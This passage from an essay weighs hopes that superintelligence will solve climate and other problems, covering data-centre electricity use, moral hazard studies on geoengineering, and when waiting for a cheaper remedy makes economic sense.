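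It also overstates the climate risk when it suggests that trying to build superintelligence could itself cause human extinction. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and would use just under 3 per cent by 2030. This does real harm, especially near the power plants, but it is a small part of climate change. The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, more than data centres would add. However, it saw nothing under way that would ensure people adopted them, so these applications are another available remedy that is not yet widely used.

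### Does hope of rescue weaken effort?

The paper cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as an example of the thinking it opposes. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Schmidt said that the world was not going to meet its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to do so, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. By his account, the obstacle is a failure to organise, so his bet can succeed only if AI improves coordination or makes clean energy so cheap that countries need less coordination. Cheap solar panels show that the second is possible.

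His remark also raises the worry that people who expect rescue will stop trying. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested this with superintelligence, but psychologists and economists have tested it with geoengineering. Geoengineering is deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

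The findings are mixed:

- In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues reported that Germans who had learned about the particles bought more carbon offsets than people who hadn't.
- In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo reported an experiment with 2,284 Americans. Learning about geoengineering had no meaningful effect on their donations to climate charities or their support for a carbon tax.
- In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that reading about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening to Americans, which in turn weakened their support for cutting emissions.
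- In 2014 Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens found that people who had read about rapid scientific progress were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways.

One possible explanation is that a frightening remedy reminds people how serious the problem is, while general faith in progress reassures them. Optimistic talk about superintelligence is more like the rapid progress in the 2014 study than like the particles, so it may be more likely to weaken effort. This is a guess based on a few studies, most of which measured reactions to a short text.

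The public may also be the wrong group to study, because ministers and executives make most decisions about known remedies. In a 2022 experiment by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, some players acted as citizens who could pay to prevent a simulated climate disaster, and one acted as a policymaker who could use geoengineering. The citizens kept paying even when the policymaker used it. But the policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would stop paying, so they often held back a technology that would have helped everyone.

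It is sometimes sensible to wait for a better remedy. Suppose a city's pipes would cost $100 million today, and there is some chance that superintelligence will cut the price to $10 million in five years. If dirty water does $15 million of harm a year, waiting allows $75 million of harm in order to save at most $90 million, so it makes sense only if the chance is above 83 per cent. If the harm is $5 million a year, a 28 per cent chance is enough. By the same reasoning, a ministry should not wait to hand out rehydration salts, which cost little and save lives within days, but it might wait to replace an expensive system that still works tolerably well. This reasoning holds only if price is the sole obstacle. If the city also needs the consent of twenty owners, it could wait five years for cheaper pipes and still not be allowed to lay them.
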